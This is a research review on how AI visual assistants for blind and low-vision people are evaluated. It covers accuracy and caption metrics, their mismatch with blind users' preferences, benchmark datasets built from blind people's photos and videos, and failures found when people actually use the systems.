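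The interviewees didn't get everything they asked for. One man wanted obstacle warnings precise "to half a second", but VIA-Agent's typical delay is 2.8 seconds, and the researchers say it is not meant for split-second obstacle avoidance. Nine of the 15 welcomed the idea of a hands-free device. Zhao and colleagues tried smart glasses, but the camera images were too poor and nobody could operate the menus without sight. They settled on a phone, so a cane user may face the same problem that Mascetti and colleagues' participants reported in 2015.

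### What early interviews can miss

People's wishes change as they learn what is possible. Six of the 24 people whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed revised their own top five wishes after going through the researchers' tasks. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance*, Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues (2026) observed a similar change over two months. They gave five blind and low-vision co-designers an app in which the user describes a camera tool in ordinary language and an AI agent writes the code. The co-designers made 37 tools. They began with practical ones, such as a tool for locating cooking ingredients, and later tried others, such as one for checking moves in a chess game. One co-designer said they already had a good grip on the basics and had started to think about what might simply make life better. A single interview at the start of the project would probably have captured only the practical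 wishes.

Some of these tools match the gaps that Gamage and colleagues found. One woman built a mail sorter and a makeup checker, which match the requests for sorting items and checking appearance. All five co-designers wanted a tool for finding their Uber, and two tried to build one. Another co-designer made a light detector, although the one in Seeing AI already suited him. Seeing AI's detector uses tones, which a deafblind person can't hear, while his gives descriptions in words that a braille display can show. A team that asked him only about his own needs would not have learned of this problem.

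These co-designers were unusually skilled with technology. They included two doctoral students, a software engineer and an accessibility engineer, and Seehorn and colleagues chose them partly because the app required some software development experience. Other early studies also draw on a narrow group. The research for *Touvigation* (2026), a system for finding objects in unfamiliar rooms, began with interviews of eight people aged 19 to 31, recruited through social media, who all used AI assistance in daily life. Such people can explain what is wrong with current tools, but they are less able to speak for older people or for those who tried an assistant once and gave up.

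Participants can be involved from the start without making the main decisions. In *Smart Glasses for CVI* (2025), two people with cerebral visual impairment spent 17 and 18 hours on co-design over eight months and became co-authors. They were far more involved than most participants, but the researchers still chose the type of device.

In *Indoor Navigation for People With Visual Impairment in Canada*, Kaboré, Annan and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 visually impaired people, rehabilitation specialists and industry partners on a navigation platform called Edge A-Eye. Participants' feedback led the team to drop the gyroscope, which was awkward to use and drained the battery, improve the iPhone version and add hands-free navigation. The technical, clinical and user groups sometimes disagreed about what was feasible and how long it would take, and the team needed regular meetings to resolve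 this. The study reports no comparison with a version designed without users, so it doesn't show how much their involvement improved the platform.

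## What does an accuracy score measure, and what does it leave out?

An accuracy score measures how often a system's output matches stored correct answers, and for many published systems it is the only evidence that they work. Ahmadi and colleagues found signs in 74 of 100 papers that researchers had considered how their systems might fail, but they counted any reported accuracy figure as a sign. Only 32 papers explained when the system would fail, 22 gave an example of a failure, and two discussed the consequences.

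Of the 27 papers with a human study, 12 gave examples of failures, compared with 10 of the other 73. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that failures go unnoticed when nobody tries the system. But it may be that careful teams are more likely both to run a study and to report failures.

### The scores that papers report

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. It can mislead when the thing that matters is rare. Suppose a developer tests a warning system on 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show a step down. A system that never warns of anything is right about the other 950, so its accuracy is 95 per cent.

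Precision and recall avoid this problem by leaving out the photographs where the system correctly stays silent. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, TP/(TP + FP), where TP (true positives) is the number of correct warnings and FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms. Recall is the share of real steps that the system warns about, TP/(TP + FN), where FN (false negatives) is the number of missed steps. If a system gives 60 warnings and correctly identifies 40 of the 50 real steps, its precision is 40/60, or 67 per cent, and its recall is 40/50, or 80 per cent. Its accuracy is 97 per cent, only two percentage points better than the system that never warns.

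Object detectors must locate objects as well as name them, so researchers usually report mean average precision. The detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with a box that a person drew. The area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, must reach a threshold, often 0.5. The evaluator goes through the boxes from most to least confident and notes the precision at each correct one. If the photographs contain two doors, and the detector's three "door" boxes are right, wrong and right in that order, the precision is 1/1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second. The average precision for doors is then (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. The final score is the mean over all categories, so frisbees count as much as cars if both are on the list.

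Researchers often score a description by counting the words it shares with a reference sentence written by a person. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, compares sequences of one to four words. If pₙ is the share of the description's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference sentence, BLEU = B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4), where B is a penalty for descriptions shorter than the reference.

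Suppose the reference is "take two tablets twice a day with food" and the system's output is "take ten tablets twice a day with food". The output shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 pairs of consecutive words, 4 of its 6 triples and 3 of its 5 four-word sequences. Multiplying these shares gives 0.25, and the BLEU score is the fourth root of that, 0.71. Another output, "have two pills with breakfast and with dinner", means nearly the same as the reference but scores 0 because it shares no pair of consecutive words with it. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole collection of sentences, which evens out such extreme scores but still doesn't distinguish a wrong number from a harmless synonym.

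CIDEr, a score made for image captions, compares the output with captions by several people and gives rarer words and phrases more weight. The weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the number whose captions contain the word or phrase. Among 10,000 images, a word found in the captions of 2,000 has a weight of 1.6, and a word found in the captions of 10 has a weight of 6.9. The score depends on how similar the weighted counts are in the output and the human captions. This sensibly makes "ibuprofen" count for more than "table", but rare words aren't always the important ones. "Two" is common in captions, so getting the number of tablets wrong would lower the score only slightly.

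*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most tasks in AI assistance for visually impaired people rely on scores like BLEU and CIDEr, which compare an answer's wording with a reference answer. The paper lists 12 ways an answer can fail, including omitting evidence, giving unsafe advice and not asking for clarification when the request is unclear. An answer can fail in any of these ways and still share most of its words with the reference.

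### From the photograph to the finished task

A blind man who wants to know how long to bake a frozen pie has to complete several steps, and the scores above cover only some of them.

| Step | Scores that cover it | A failure they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the photograph | None, if the test images are already well framed | The baking time is on the back of the box, and he photographs the front |
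| Recognition | All | Reading 45 minutes as 15 counts as just one error among many |
| Choosing what to say | BLEU and CIDEr, partly | The app describes the picture of the pie and leaves out the time |
| Wording and length | BLEU and CIDEr, partly | The time comes at the end of a long description, after he has stopped listening |
| Speech | None | The extractor fan drowns out the number |
| Understanding | None | He hears two times and doesn't realise that one is for a microwave |
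| Action | None | He knows the time but can't set the oven's touchscreen |
| Recovery from error | None | The answer is wrong, but he has no reason to take another photograph |

BLEU and CIDEr only partly measure whether a description includes the right details and words them well. They compare it with what caption writers chose to mention, and those writers may not have had the user's task, such as baking a pie, in mind.

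Small errors add up over several steps. If each of the seven steps before recovery succeeds 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds only 81 per cent of the time (0.97⁷), even though the recognition score would still be 97 per cent.

Tests often make it easier to get a clear photograph than it would be at home. For *Artificial Intelligence Smart Eyeglasses for the Detection and Description of Stationary Objects* (2026), six of the study's authors tried Ray-Ban Meta glasses, mostly with objects on a white tabletop. That is a reasonable first check of recognition, but it shows little about how well the glasses would work in a cluttered kitchen or for a user who can't see where the camera is pointing. *Prospective pilot safety, feasibility study of an optic-to-audio device for children* reports on the OrCam MyEye 2, a small camera worn on glasses, used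 by children with CLN3 disease, an inherited condition that causes blindness and cognitive decline. Their parents found that the device needed bright light and a steady, accurately positioned head. Some test sets use photographs taken by blind people, so their scores reflect the difficulty of aiming the camera.

*Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a true description that would be little help to a blind pedestrian. The description includes a car parked on the right side of the street, but not how far away the car is or how to get round it.

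A correct warning can also come too late. VIA-Agent's typical delay is 2.8 seconds, and someone walking at one metre a second would cover nearly three metres in that time, so they could reach an obstacle before the warning.

Researchers can test the later steps by measuring whether people complete a task. Healio's *AI tools demonstrate effectiveness at helping people with vision loss complete tasks* (2025) reports that Seiple and colleagues did this with 25 people with vision loss, who tried two pairs of smart glasses and two apps on 14 daily activities.

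### How an average can hide frequent errors

Even a reading assistant that is 95 per cent accurate will make errors on many days if someone uses it often. With ten uses a day and independent errors, it would make at least one error on about 40 per cent of days (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To reduce that to 5 per cent of days, it would have to be about 99.5 per cent accurate.

Ten uses a day is a lot. Participants in the VisionPal field study averaged about two, which would mean an error on about 10 per cent of days. Errors also aren't always independent. With ten uses a day, errors would occur on only 5 per cent of days if every use on those days failed, and on 50 per cent if no two errors fell on the same day. Both cases average one error every two days.

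The same 95 per cent can also hide large differences in accuracy between types of object. Suppose nine tenths of the test items are flat and one tenth are curved, and the reader is 99 per cent accurate on the flat ones. Its accuracy on the curved ones must then be 59 per cent, since 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. Someone who mainly reads letters gets close to 99 per cent, while someone who mainly reads pill bottles gets close to 59 per cent. The published figure fits neither of them because it depends on the mix of items the developer chose.

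Real differences have been even larger. Granquist, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation and Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Vision Aids*, tested the OrCam MyEye 1 and the version of Seeing AI available at the time. Both recognised more than 95 per cent of the text in flat, plain documents, but only 13 to 57 per cent of formatted text on curved surfaces. Current systems are much better, so these figures are out of date, but the arithmetic still applies to any system that recognises some objects less reliably than others.

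Granquist and colleagues also asked seven visually impaired people, all new to both aids, to attempt 12 everyday reading tasks. They completed 71 per cent with the OrCam and 55 per cent with Seeing AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both figures are well below 95 per cent. Text that was harder to read than a plain document and difficulty using the aids may both have contributed to the gap, but the totals don't separate the two. The researchers also blindfolded the three participants who had some sight, so the results don't show how people might use partial sight to aim the camera.

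Lighting can have a similar effect. In *Artificial vision*, a study of 20 people with inherited retinal disease, 15 said the OrCam's text recognition worked well in good light, but it was less reliable in dim rooms. Seventeen of the 20 did not continue with the device afterwards. Common reasons included its price, missing features such as help with navigation, and already owning something similar, none of which an accuracy score measures.

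### Why errors should not all count the same

An ordinary accuracy score gives every error the same weight. Suppose two assistants are each tested on 1,000 pieces of text. One makes 50 errors, all in advertising slogans. The other makes 20 errors, 15 in slogans and five in medicine doses. The second scores higher, 98 per cent against 95, but most people would rather use the first for their medicines.

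An alternative is to weight each kind of error by how serious it is and add up the weights. If a wrong slogan counts as 1 and a wrong dose as 100, the first reader's total is 50 and the second's is 515. The weights are hard to choose because they depend on the user. Someone with a nut allergy might give a missed ingredient the highest weight, while for someone else it might hardly matter.

An accuracy score also counts abstentions as wrong answers. An assistant that tells the user it can't read the dose in 5 per cent of cases gets the same score as one that gives a wrong dose in 5 per cent. An abstention is a nuisance, but the user at least knows to try again or ask somebody.

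Tests with blind users can also weight every item equally. An early test of the OrCam with blind patients had ten items, including a menu, a distant sign and a newspaper headline, and the score was the number the device read out correctly. *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Public Health* points out that the items were not weighted by importance.

Sighted raters alone can't determine how much each kind of error should count. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people judged some kinds of error in image descriptions as more severe than others, and they judged errors about colour and type more harshly when they could see the picture. These ratings measure how bad an error seems, which may differ from the harm it does to someone who acts on it.

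A good accuracy score on one part of a task can hide a problem in another. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that the VisionPal app's first descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. But when participants asked follow-up questions, 22.2 per cent of the answers were incorrect and the app abstained on another 10.8 per cent. These questions included checks on medicines and food safety, so a test of the descriptions alone would have missed some of the most serious errors.

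### Do description scores match what blind readers prefer?

Word-overlap scores depend on who wrote the reference captions. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) notes that these captions often reflect the preferences of sighted annotators. A description that suits a blind reader better may therefore score lower because it differs from the reference captions.

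Some newer scores don't need a reference sentence. The best known is CLIPScore, which uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors (lists of numbers). The score is the cosine of the angle between the image and description vectors, or zero if the cosine is negative. A description that fits the image gets a high score.

Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, argue that a description must suit the context in which an image appears as well as the image itself. Their example is a photograph of a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in front. A description of the gazebo is helpful if the photograph illustrates an article on gazebos, but not if the article is about sculpture. Its CLIPScore is the same in both cases because the calculation doesn't include the article.

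To test this, they placed images in Wikipedia articles and had 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people rate the descriptions. The comparison covered 68 descriptions, each rated by four of the blind or low-vision participants. CLIPScore scored descriptions much higher when they were paired with the right image, averaging 0.73 for real pairs and 0.43 for shuffled ones. But its correlation with the blind and low-vision participants' overall ratings was only 0.08, not significantly different from zero. A description's relevance to the article predicted those ratings about as strongly as how well it helped people imagine the picture.

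When Kreiss and colleagues added the article to the formula, the correlation rose to .20. This is encouraging, but with 68 descriptions the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −.04 to .42. The improved score may still have little or no relation to what these readers valued.

Another score, SPURTS, did correlate with the blind and low-vision participants' ratings, even though it doesn't use the image. This was mostly because these participants tended to prefer longer descriptions, which also get higher SPURTS scores. Length alone explained 15.2 per cent of the variation in their ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this only to 16.6 per cent. Tuning a system to this score could therefore make its descriptions longer without making them more accurate.

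The sighted participants showed no such preference for length. Otherwise the two groups' ratings were significantly correlated on every question, so sighted people may have some sense of what makes a description useful. CLIPScore didn't match the sighted participants' ratings either.

*How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper contrast for navigation. CLIPScore had a correlation of .51 with sighted people's ratings on a standard set of photographs, but −.02 with blind and low-vision people's overall ratings of descriptions meant for navigation. BLIP-S, the best existing score tested, had a correlation of .10 with those overall ratings.

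An and colleagues then trained their own score and report that it matches these preferences better. It improved on BLIP-S by only 0.002, which is far too small to mean anything with 98 rated descriptions, and it did slightly worse on a second measure. Pairs of participants who answered the same questions gave the same rating only 22 to 41 per cent of the time, which limits how well any single score could match their preferences.

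Their comments explain some of the disagreement. One participant preferred distances in steps and another in metres. Two who had once been able to see liked hearing about colours, while others found them irrelevant. Several disliked general warnings to watch out for cars or pedestrians. All six people in the first round wanted concise descriptions, unlike the participants in the Wikipedia study. This is probably because they were thinking about finding their way somewhere, not reading an article at home.

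Descriptions that follow accessibility guidelines may not be the ones blind people prefer, either. Psychias and Gao (2026), in *AD4EDU*, turned professional guidance on describing lecture videos into 45 rules. When two descriptions differed on one kind of rule, an AI judge chose the one that followed it in 88.3 per cent of the pairs it could decide. But when four blind and low-vision people compared 400 pairs, they didn't necessarily prefer the descriptions that followed the rules, especially the rules on length. However, they heard each description by itself rather than in a pause in the lecture, so they had less reason to want it short.

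A blind listener may like a description that is false, so preference can't replace accuracy. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), a study of audio description for videos, therefore gave sighted participants a different task from blind and low-vision participants. The sighted raters could check the descriptions against the picture, while the blind and low-vision listeners could judge whether the soundtrack made sense without the picture.

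Developers can improve the scoring method. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) retrained CLIP to give higher scores to texts that replace an image than to captions that accompany one, and the new scores correlate with blind and low-vision people's judgements. Kim and colleagues consulted blind and low-vision people about what makes a good description, then had 25 sighted people rate about 2,100 descriptions on criteria based on those consultations. Using sighted raters made it practical to collect many ratings, but a score that matches them mainly reflects how sighted people apply the criteria.

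### Being right once and being right every time

Current models make far fewer errors than the readers of 2021, but they can still answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families of four, and the questions within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

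The usual score, single-try accuracy, is the share of the six answers to a question that are correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. If five of the six are correct, single-try accuracy is 83 per cent, but the chance of drawing four correct answers is only 33 per cent, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. Multiplying these chances for the four questions in a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are correct.

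The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they had only an 85.8 per cent chance of getting a whole family right. This stricter measure also separates models with similar single-try scores. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did better because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Asking again will therefore catch some errors but repeat others.

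Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, most often misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with mathematics. Reading text in images and counting objects were among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for models. In 40 per cent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, the kind of error that sounds plausible to someone who can't see the image.

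These figures aren't error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes the test harder than a typical day's questions. On the other hand, they didn't design it around pictures taken by blind people, which can be blurred or missing labels. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8 per cent of the original questions right.

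### What component scores are good for

Tests of a single component, such as recognition, are cheap and repeatable, and they give every model the same questions. They can also produce more data. The 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* produced 58,752 answers, while 20 people using VisionPal for two weeks asked 626 follow-up questions. A team can't repeat a field study every time a supplier updates its model, but it can rerun a stored test overnight to check whether text recognition has become worse.

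Component scores also help to locate a fault. If users can't find out a baking time, the cause could be the camera, the model or the wording, and testing recognition separately can rule out one of these. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) acknowledges that automatic scores are efficient, objective and reproducible, but criticises them for favouring surface similarity over what people value.

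Accuracy scores are most informative when they are low. If an assistant reads only 59 per cent of pill bottles correctly, users can't rely on it for the dose, however clear its voice is. They might do better by trying again, but only if they realise that the first attempt failed, and they won't if the wrong answer sounds like a correct one. If failures were always obvious and attempts were independent, a second try would raise the success rate to 83 per cent (1 − 0.41²).

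A good score supports a much weaker conclusion than a bad one, because every later step can still go wrong. Developers can use component tests to reject poor systems before asking anyone to try them. For example, they don't need blind volunteers to show that a text reader will fail on pill bottles if it recognises only 13 per cent of the text on curved labels. Even if it recognises 99 per cent, developers still have to test it with blind people, because only people using it can show whether they get the right dose.

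## How do models perform on photographs and questions from blind people?

Models make far more mistakes when a photograph is blurred, badly framed or rotated, as blind people's photographs often are. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on blind people's photographs of household products. The most accurate model identified 98 per cent of the products in clear photographs, but 75 per cent in photographs with defects.

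In this kind of test, blind people's only role is to take the photographs and sometimes ask the questions. The scores measure how well a model handles real blur and real questions, but not whether the photographer would have understood, trusted or acted on the answer, because the photographer never hears it.

### Photographs and videos from blind people's phones

VizWiz, the best-known collection, began as a phone app. A blind person took a picture, recorded a question and received an answer from, for example, paid online workers or people on social media. Over four years from May 2011, the app's 11,045 users asked 72,205 questions. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned 31,173 of these into a public collection for training and testing models. They used only questions that people had agreed to share, and replaced the recordings with transcripts to hide the voices.

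They also removed pictures that might identify someone, including prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail. This protected people's privacy, but it means the collection under-represents some of the documents that are most important to read correctly.

Ten sighted online workers then wrote a brief answer to each question or marked it as unanswerable. For 28.6 per cent of the questions, at least half of the workers said the picture was too poor or didn't show the answer. Such questions are rare in standard image sets, because sighted people have usually checked the pictures and write the questions while looking at them. The VizWiz questions are also less tidy. Some, such as "oven set to thanks?", are missing their first words because the recording started late.

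The first models did badly on VizWiz. Three trained on a standard question set answered about 14 per cent of its questions correctly. After retraining on VizWiz, the best one reached 47.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for people. But nearly three quarters of its improvement came from unanswerable questions, where the correct response was to say so. Its accuracy on those rose from 6 to 78 per cent, while its accuracy on questions that needed an answer other than yes, no or a number rose only from 14 to 29 per cent. Current models are much better, but a single score may still not show whether a model has become better at interpreting photographs or only abstains more often.

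The other main collection, *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021), is for recognisers that users train themselves, for example by filming their keys a few times so that the phone can recognise them later. For this collection, 77 blind and low-vision people made 3,822 videos of 486 of their belongings, filming the objects first on their own and then among other objects. The researchers chose video because a person who can't see the screen is more likely to capture the object in some frames of a video than in a single photo.

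In the main test, a model learned from the videos of single objects, then had to name the object in every frame of the cluttered ones. The best method in 2021 was right in 54 per cent of frames. Accuracy varied between users, and with one method it was as low as 25 per cent for some of them. A current model would probably do much better, but few other tests report how much accuracy varies from person to person.

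### Why CLIP did worse on blind people's images

*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) later used both collections to test 25 versions of CLIP, the model behind the CLIPScore measure. Each version received an image and a list of object names, and chose the name whose vector was closest to the image's. Accuracy averaged 15 percentage points lower on VizWiz and ORBIT than on two collections of pictures from the web. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

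Poor photography was only part of the reason. In ORBIT's videos of single objects, CLIP recognised everyday items such as keys 58.9 per cent of the time, but items that only blind people use, such as white canes, just 36.5 per cent. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 50.9 and 22.6 per cent. The same group of people filmed both kinds of object, so camera work probably doesn't explain much of this difference. Some of the worst results were for braille note-takers, talking-book players and the small devices that signal when a cup is full.

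A likelier explanation is that few of CLIP's training images showed these objects. Massiceti and colleagues found that captions in three large collections of training images mentioned objects for blind people about 16 times less often than everyday objects. Versions of CLIP trained on more data did better on both kinds of object, but the gap between the two stayed about the same. Giving CLIP five examples of an object sometimes narrowed the gap.

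Developers build other tools on CLIP, so those tools can have the same weaknesses. CLIPScore, for instance, might give a low score to a correct description of a white cane because CLIP doesn't recognise the cane.

### Clear and defective photographs of products

*VIAssist* (2024) reports that the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, a model of the time, was 26.4 per cent lower on VizWiz than on a standard question set. This comparison can't isolate the effect of photo quality, because the two sets also differ in their questions and objects. Garg and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing clear and defective photographs within VizWiz.

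The study began with a survey of 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States, all of whom used screen readers and AI description tools. More than 80 per cent had a degree, so they were probably more at ease with technology than most blind people. About two thirds said they would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a food label, and 45 per cent said the same of a medicine label.

Two thirds of respondents said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part of identifying a product, and most needed two or three attempts. Some apps tell users when a photograph is poor, but only six of the 86 felt very or extremely confident that they would know what was wrong with it. One respondent pointed out that many users have been blind since birth, and that an app has to tell them how to fix the problem.

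The most common error for the blind users was an accurate description that left out a detail they needed, such as the name of a lipstick colour or the kind of beans in a can. Other errors were harder to notice. One user, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, had an app that identified canned pears as canned peaches.

Garg and colleagues used these answers to decide what would count as correct. A caption had to give the product, the brand and the variety, so "a can of Campbell's soup" would fail if the label also showed the flavour. They selected VizWiz photographs of single packaged products and excluded any whose product they could not identify themselves, which left 729 clear photographs and 1,130 with defects. Four researchers marked all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written each one.

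| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.4% | 95.9% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Blurred only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.7% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Badly framed only | 250 | 84.0% | 76.0% | 56.4% | 50.8% |
| Rotated only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 36.4% |
| Any single defect | 460 | 83.0% | 78.5% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| Several defects | 670 | 69.3% | 66.4% | 35.7% | 27.9% |
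| All with defects | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 44.1% | 36.4% |

GPT-4.1's error rate was 25.1 per cent on defective photographs and 1.6 per cent on clear ones, although sighted people had identified the product in every defective photograph. Several defects appeared together in 59 per cent of the defective photographs.

The researchers estimated the effect of each defect across all four models while holding the other defects constant. Blur reduced the odds of a correct answer by 88 per cent, bad framing by 84 per cent and rotation by 80 per cent. Odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so they can fall much further than accuracy. GPT-4.1 gave about 60 correct answers for each wrong one on clear photographs, and 3.6 on photographs whose only defect was blur. Its odds fell by 94 per cent but its accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, from fewer than two wrong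 answers in every 100 to about 22.

Small changes in camera aim could decide whether a model identified a product. Three models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred, sideways photograph that cut off half of the "M". All three succeeded with another photograph that was equally blurred and sideways but showed the whole "M". Mistakes could also sound plausible, as when Gemini described a can of kidney beans in a blurred photograph as sliced strawberries in syrup.

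Curved labels were less of a problem for GPT-4.1 than for the reading aids that Granquist and colleagues tested. In clear photographs, the model identified 98.5 per cent of products with rounded labels, about the same as for other products. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a model can identify a product without reading all of its text, but they suggest that an unsteady camera is now a bigger problem than a curved label.

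The 75 per cent figure isn't an error rate for daily life. The test left out photographs that nobody could identify, where a model should decline to answer. The models also got only one photograph of each product, whereas most of the survey's respondents take several. The photographs came from phones of the early 2010s. Newer cameras probably produce less blur, but the user still has to get the label into the picture. The whole research team was sighted, including the four who did the marking. They could check whether a caption was true, but they had to rely on the survey to know which details mattered.

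### Tasks that blind people chose

Garg and colleagues chose product identification before they ran their survey. A team from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University instead used a questionnaire to decide which tasks to test. Hildebrandt (2026) reports in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* that blind and visually impaired people helped refine the questions over two rounds. The researchers received replies from 106 people and removed those from anyone without a visual impairment.

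The team presented the resulting paper, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, in 2025. It covers 12 models (Hildebrandt's article says 13) and five tasks: describing images with cultural content, answering questions in several languages, reading braille from photographs, recognising objects in videos and answering questions about videos.

Most of the models did poorly on braille, which requires making out tiny dots from light and shadow. The models recognised everyday objects more reliably than assistive devices, as CLIP had. Those that did well in English were less consistent in other languages, and some replied in English to questions in another language. The models' descriptions of cultural images often left out names, symbols and text. Sighted researchers designing a test on their own might well have included several languages, but probably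 not braille.

The team also included questions that the image or video didn't contain enough information to answer. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that the models answered the hardest questions most confidently, even when the evidence was insufficient. The study suggests that targeted training can improve some of these abilities, including reading braille.

### Who films, asks, answers and judges

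Newer test sets use video. Their titles or summaries often describe the material as coming from blind people, but blind people may have done only some of the work of producing it.

| Test set | Who filmed | Who asked the questions | Who wrote the correct answers | Who judged the models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | Blind app users | The same people | Sighted online workers | Automatic comparison with the workers' answers |
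| Product identification | Blind VizWiz users | Researchers, with one standard request | Sighted researchers | The same researchers |
| EgoBlind | Blind people who post videos online | Mostly GPT-4o | University students | An AI model |
| VisAssist | Visually impaired volunteers | The same people | Annotators | An AI model |

*EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,329 clips (1,392 according to the paper's summary) from videos by blind creators on Bilibili and TikTok. The paper describes its 5,311 questions as "directly posed or verified by the blind". Blind people posed at most about 16 per cent of them, since 541 came from the videos and blind volunteers added about 300 more.

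GPT-4o wrote most of the rest while acting as a blind user, and 63 sighted volunteers helped filter them. The researchers then asked 111 blind volunteers to rate about 1,500 questions from 0 to 5 by how likely someone would be to ask them. They dropped questions with an average rating below 1, a low threshold, and applied what they had learned to the questions the blind volunteers hadn't seen.

The best model, GPT-4o, answered 59.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 87.4 per cent for people. Most models were weak on navigation and safety warnings. They also tended to answer as if a false assumption in the question were true, for instance by giving directions to a door that isn't there. Blind people are more likely to ask such questions, because they can't see that the door is missing.

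For *VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), visually impaired volunteers recorded 13,413 videos of up to 15 seconds and asked their own questions aloud. About 90 per cent of the videos contained the answer, compared with about 71 per cent of VizWiz photographs. Video may have helped by giving users more chances to capture the right detail. Some volunteers also received immediate feedback and could film again, which would have made the dataset easier than everyday use.

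An AI model scored the answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 3.30. This is an average score, so it doesn't mean that 66 per cent of the answers were right. The model scored 3.45 on questions about colour but only 2.54 on questions about depth, such as how far away something is. It also did worse when the object was partly out of the picture (2.72) than when the answer was visible (3.36).

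When a video didn't show enough, the annotators wrote advice, such as moving the camera slightly left. People in the product survey wanted this kind of help. Gao and colleagues retrained four small open models to give both the answer and the advice, but the best averaged only 1.87 out of 5 on the Chinese version of the test.

Using an AI model as the judge adds another source of error. When Zhao and colleagues inserted single faults into correct answers, including some from VisAssist, the best AI judge identified the type of fault correctly only 52.6 per cent of the time. *PAVE* (2026) tries to improve the written answers by basing them on six criteria from blind and low-vision users, including safety, brevity and directions relative to the user's position.

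Other first-person collections, including *GuideDog* (2025) and *VIABench* (2026), focus on guidance. *VIABench* contains 761 videos, totaling nearly 47 hours, that blind people recorded or shared. Its tasks include warning the user before a hazard arrives. In July 2026, *VIABench* reported that models still struggled to anticipate hazards and respond in time. All these results predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the gaps may now be smaller.

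Another task in *VIABench* is to guide someone step by step and adjust the instructions to what the person does. But a person in a recording can't respond to the model's advice. If the instruction is to move a hand to the left, the hand in the video still moves as it did during filming. Researchers can check whether the instruction suits the picture, but they need a live user to find out whether anyone could follow it.

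## What failures come to light when blind people use the systems?

When blind people use AI vision assistants, researchers find failures that tests on stored photographs seldom reveal. These include wrong answers to follow-up questions, instructions that only a sighted person could follow, and an app that accepts a request to alert the user but then gives no alert. The best evidence comes from a few small studies of systems from 2024 and 2025.

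### Do studies with people report more failures?

Ahmadi and colleagues found that papers that include a test with people give examples of failures more often than papers that don't. A failure meant that the system did something its makers didn't intend, or did nothing.

Of the papers with a human study, 12 gave an example and 15 didn't, so the odds of giving one were 0.80. Of the papers without a human study, 10 gave an example and 63 didn't, so the odds were 0.16. The odds ratio is about 5. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/12 + 1/15 + 1/10 + 1/63), or 0.52, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.8 to 14. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the true ratio could be anything from modest to very large.

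Part of the difference may arise because 15 of the 73 papers without a human study had no working system that could fail. If none of those 15 gave an example, the fairer comparison is with 10 of the remaining 58 papers, and the ratio falls to 3.8 (interval 1.4 to 11). Researchers would need to list a system's known failures before and after a human study to find out whether human studies reveal failures or careful teams report more of them.

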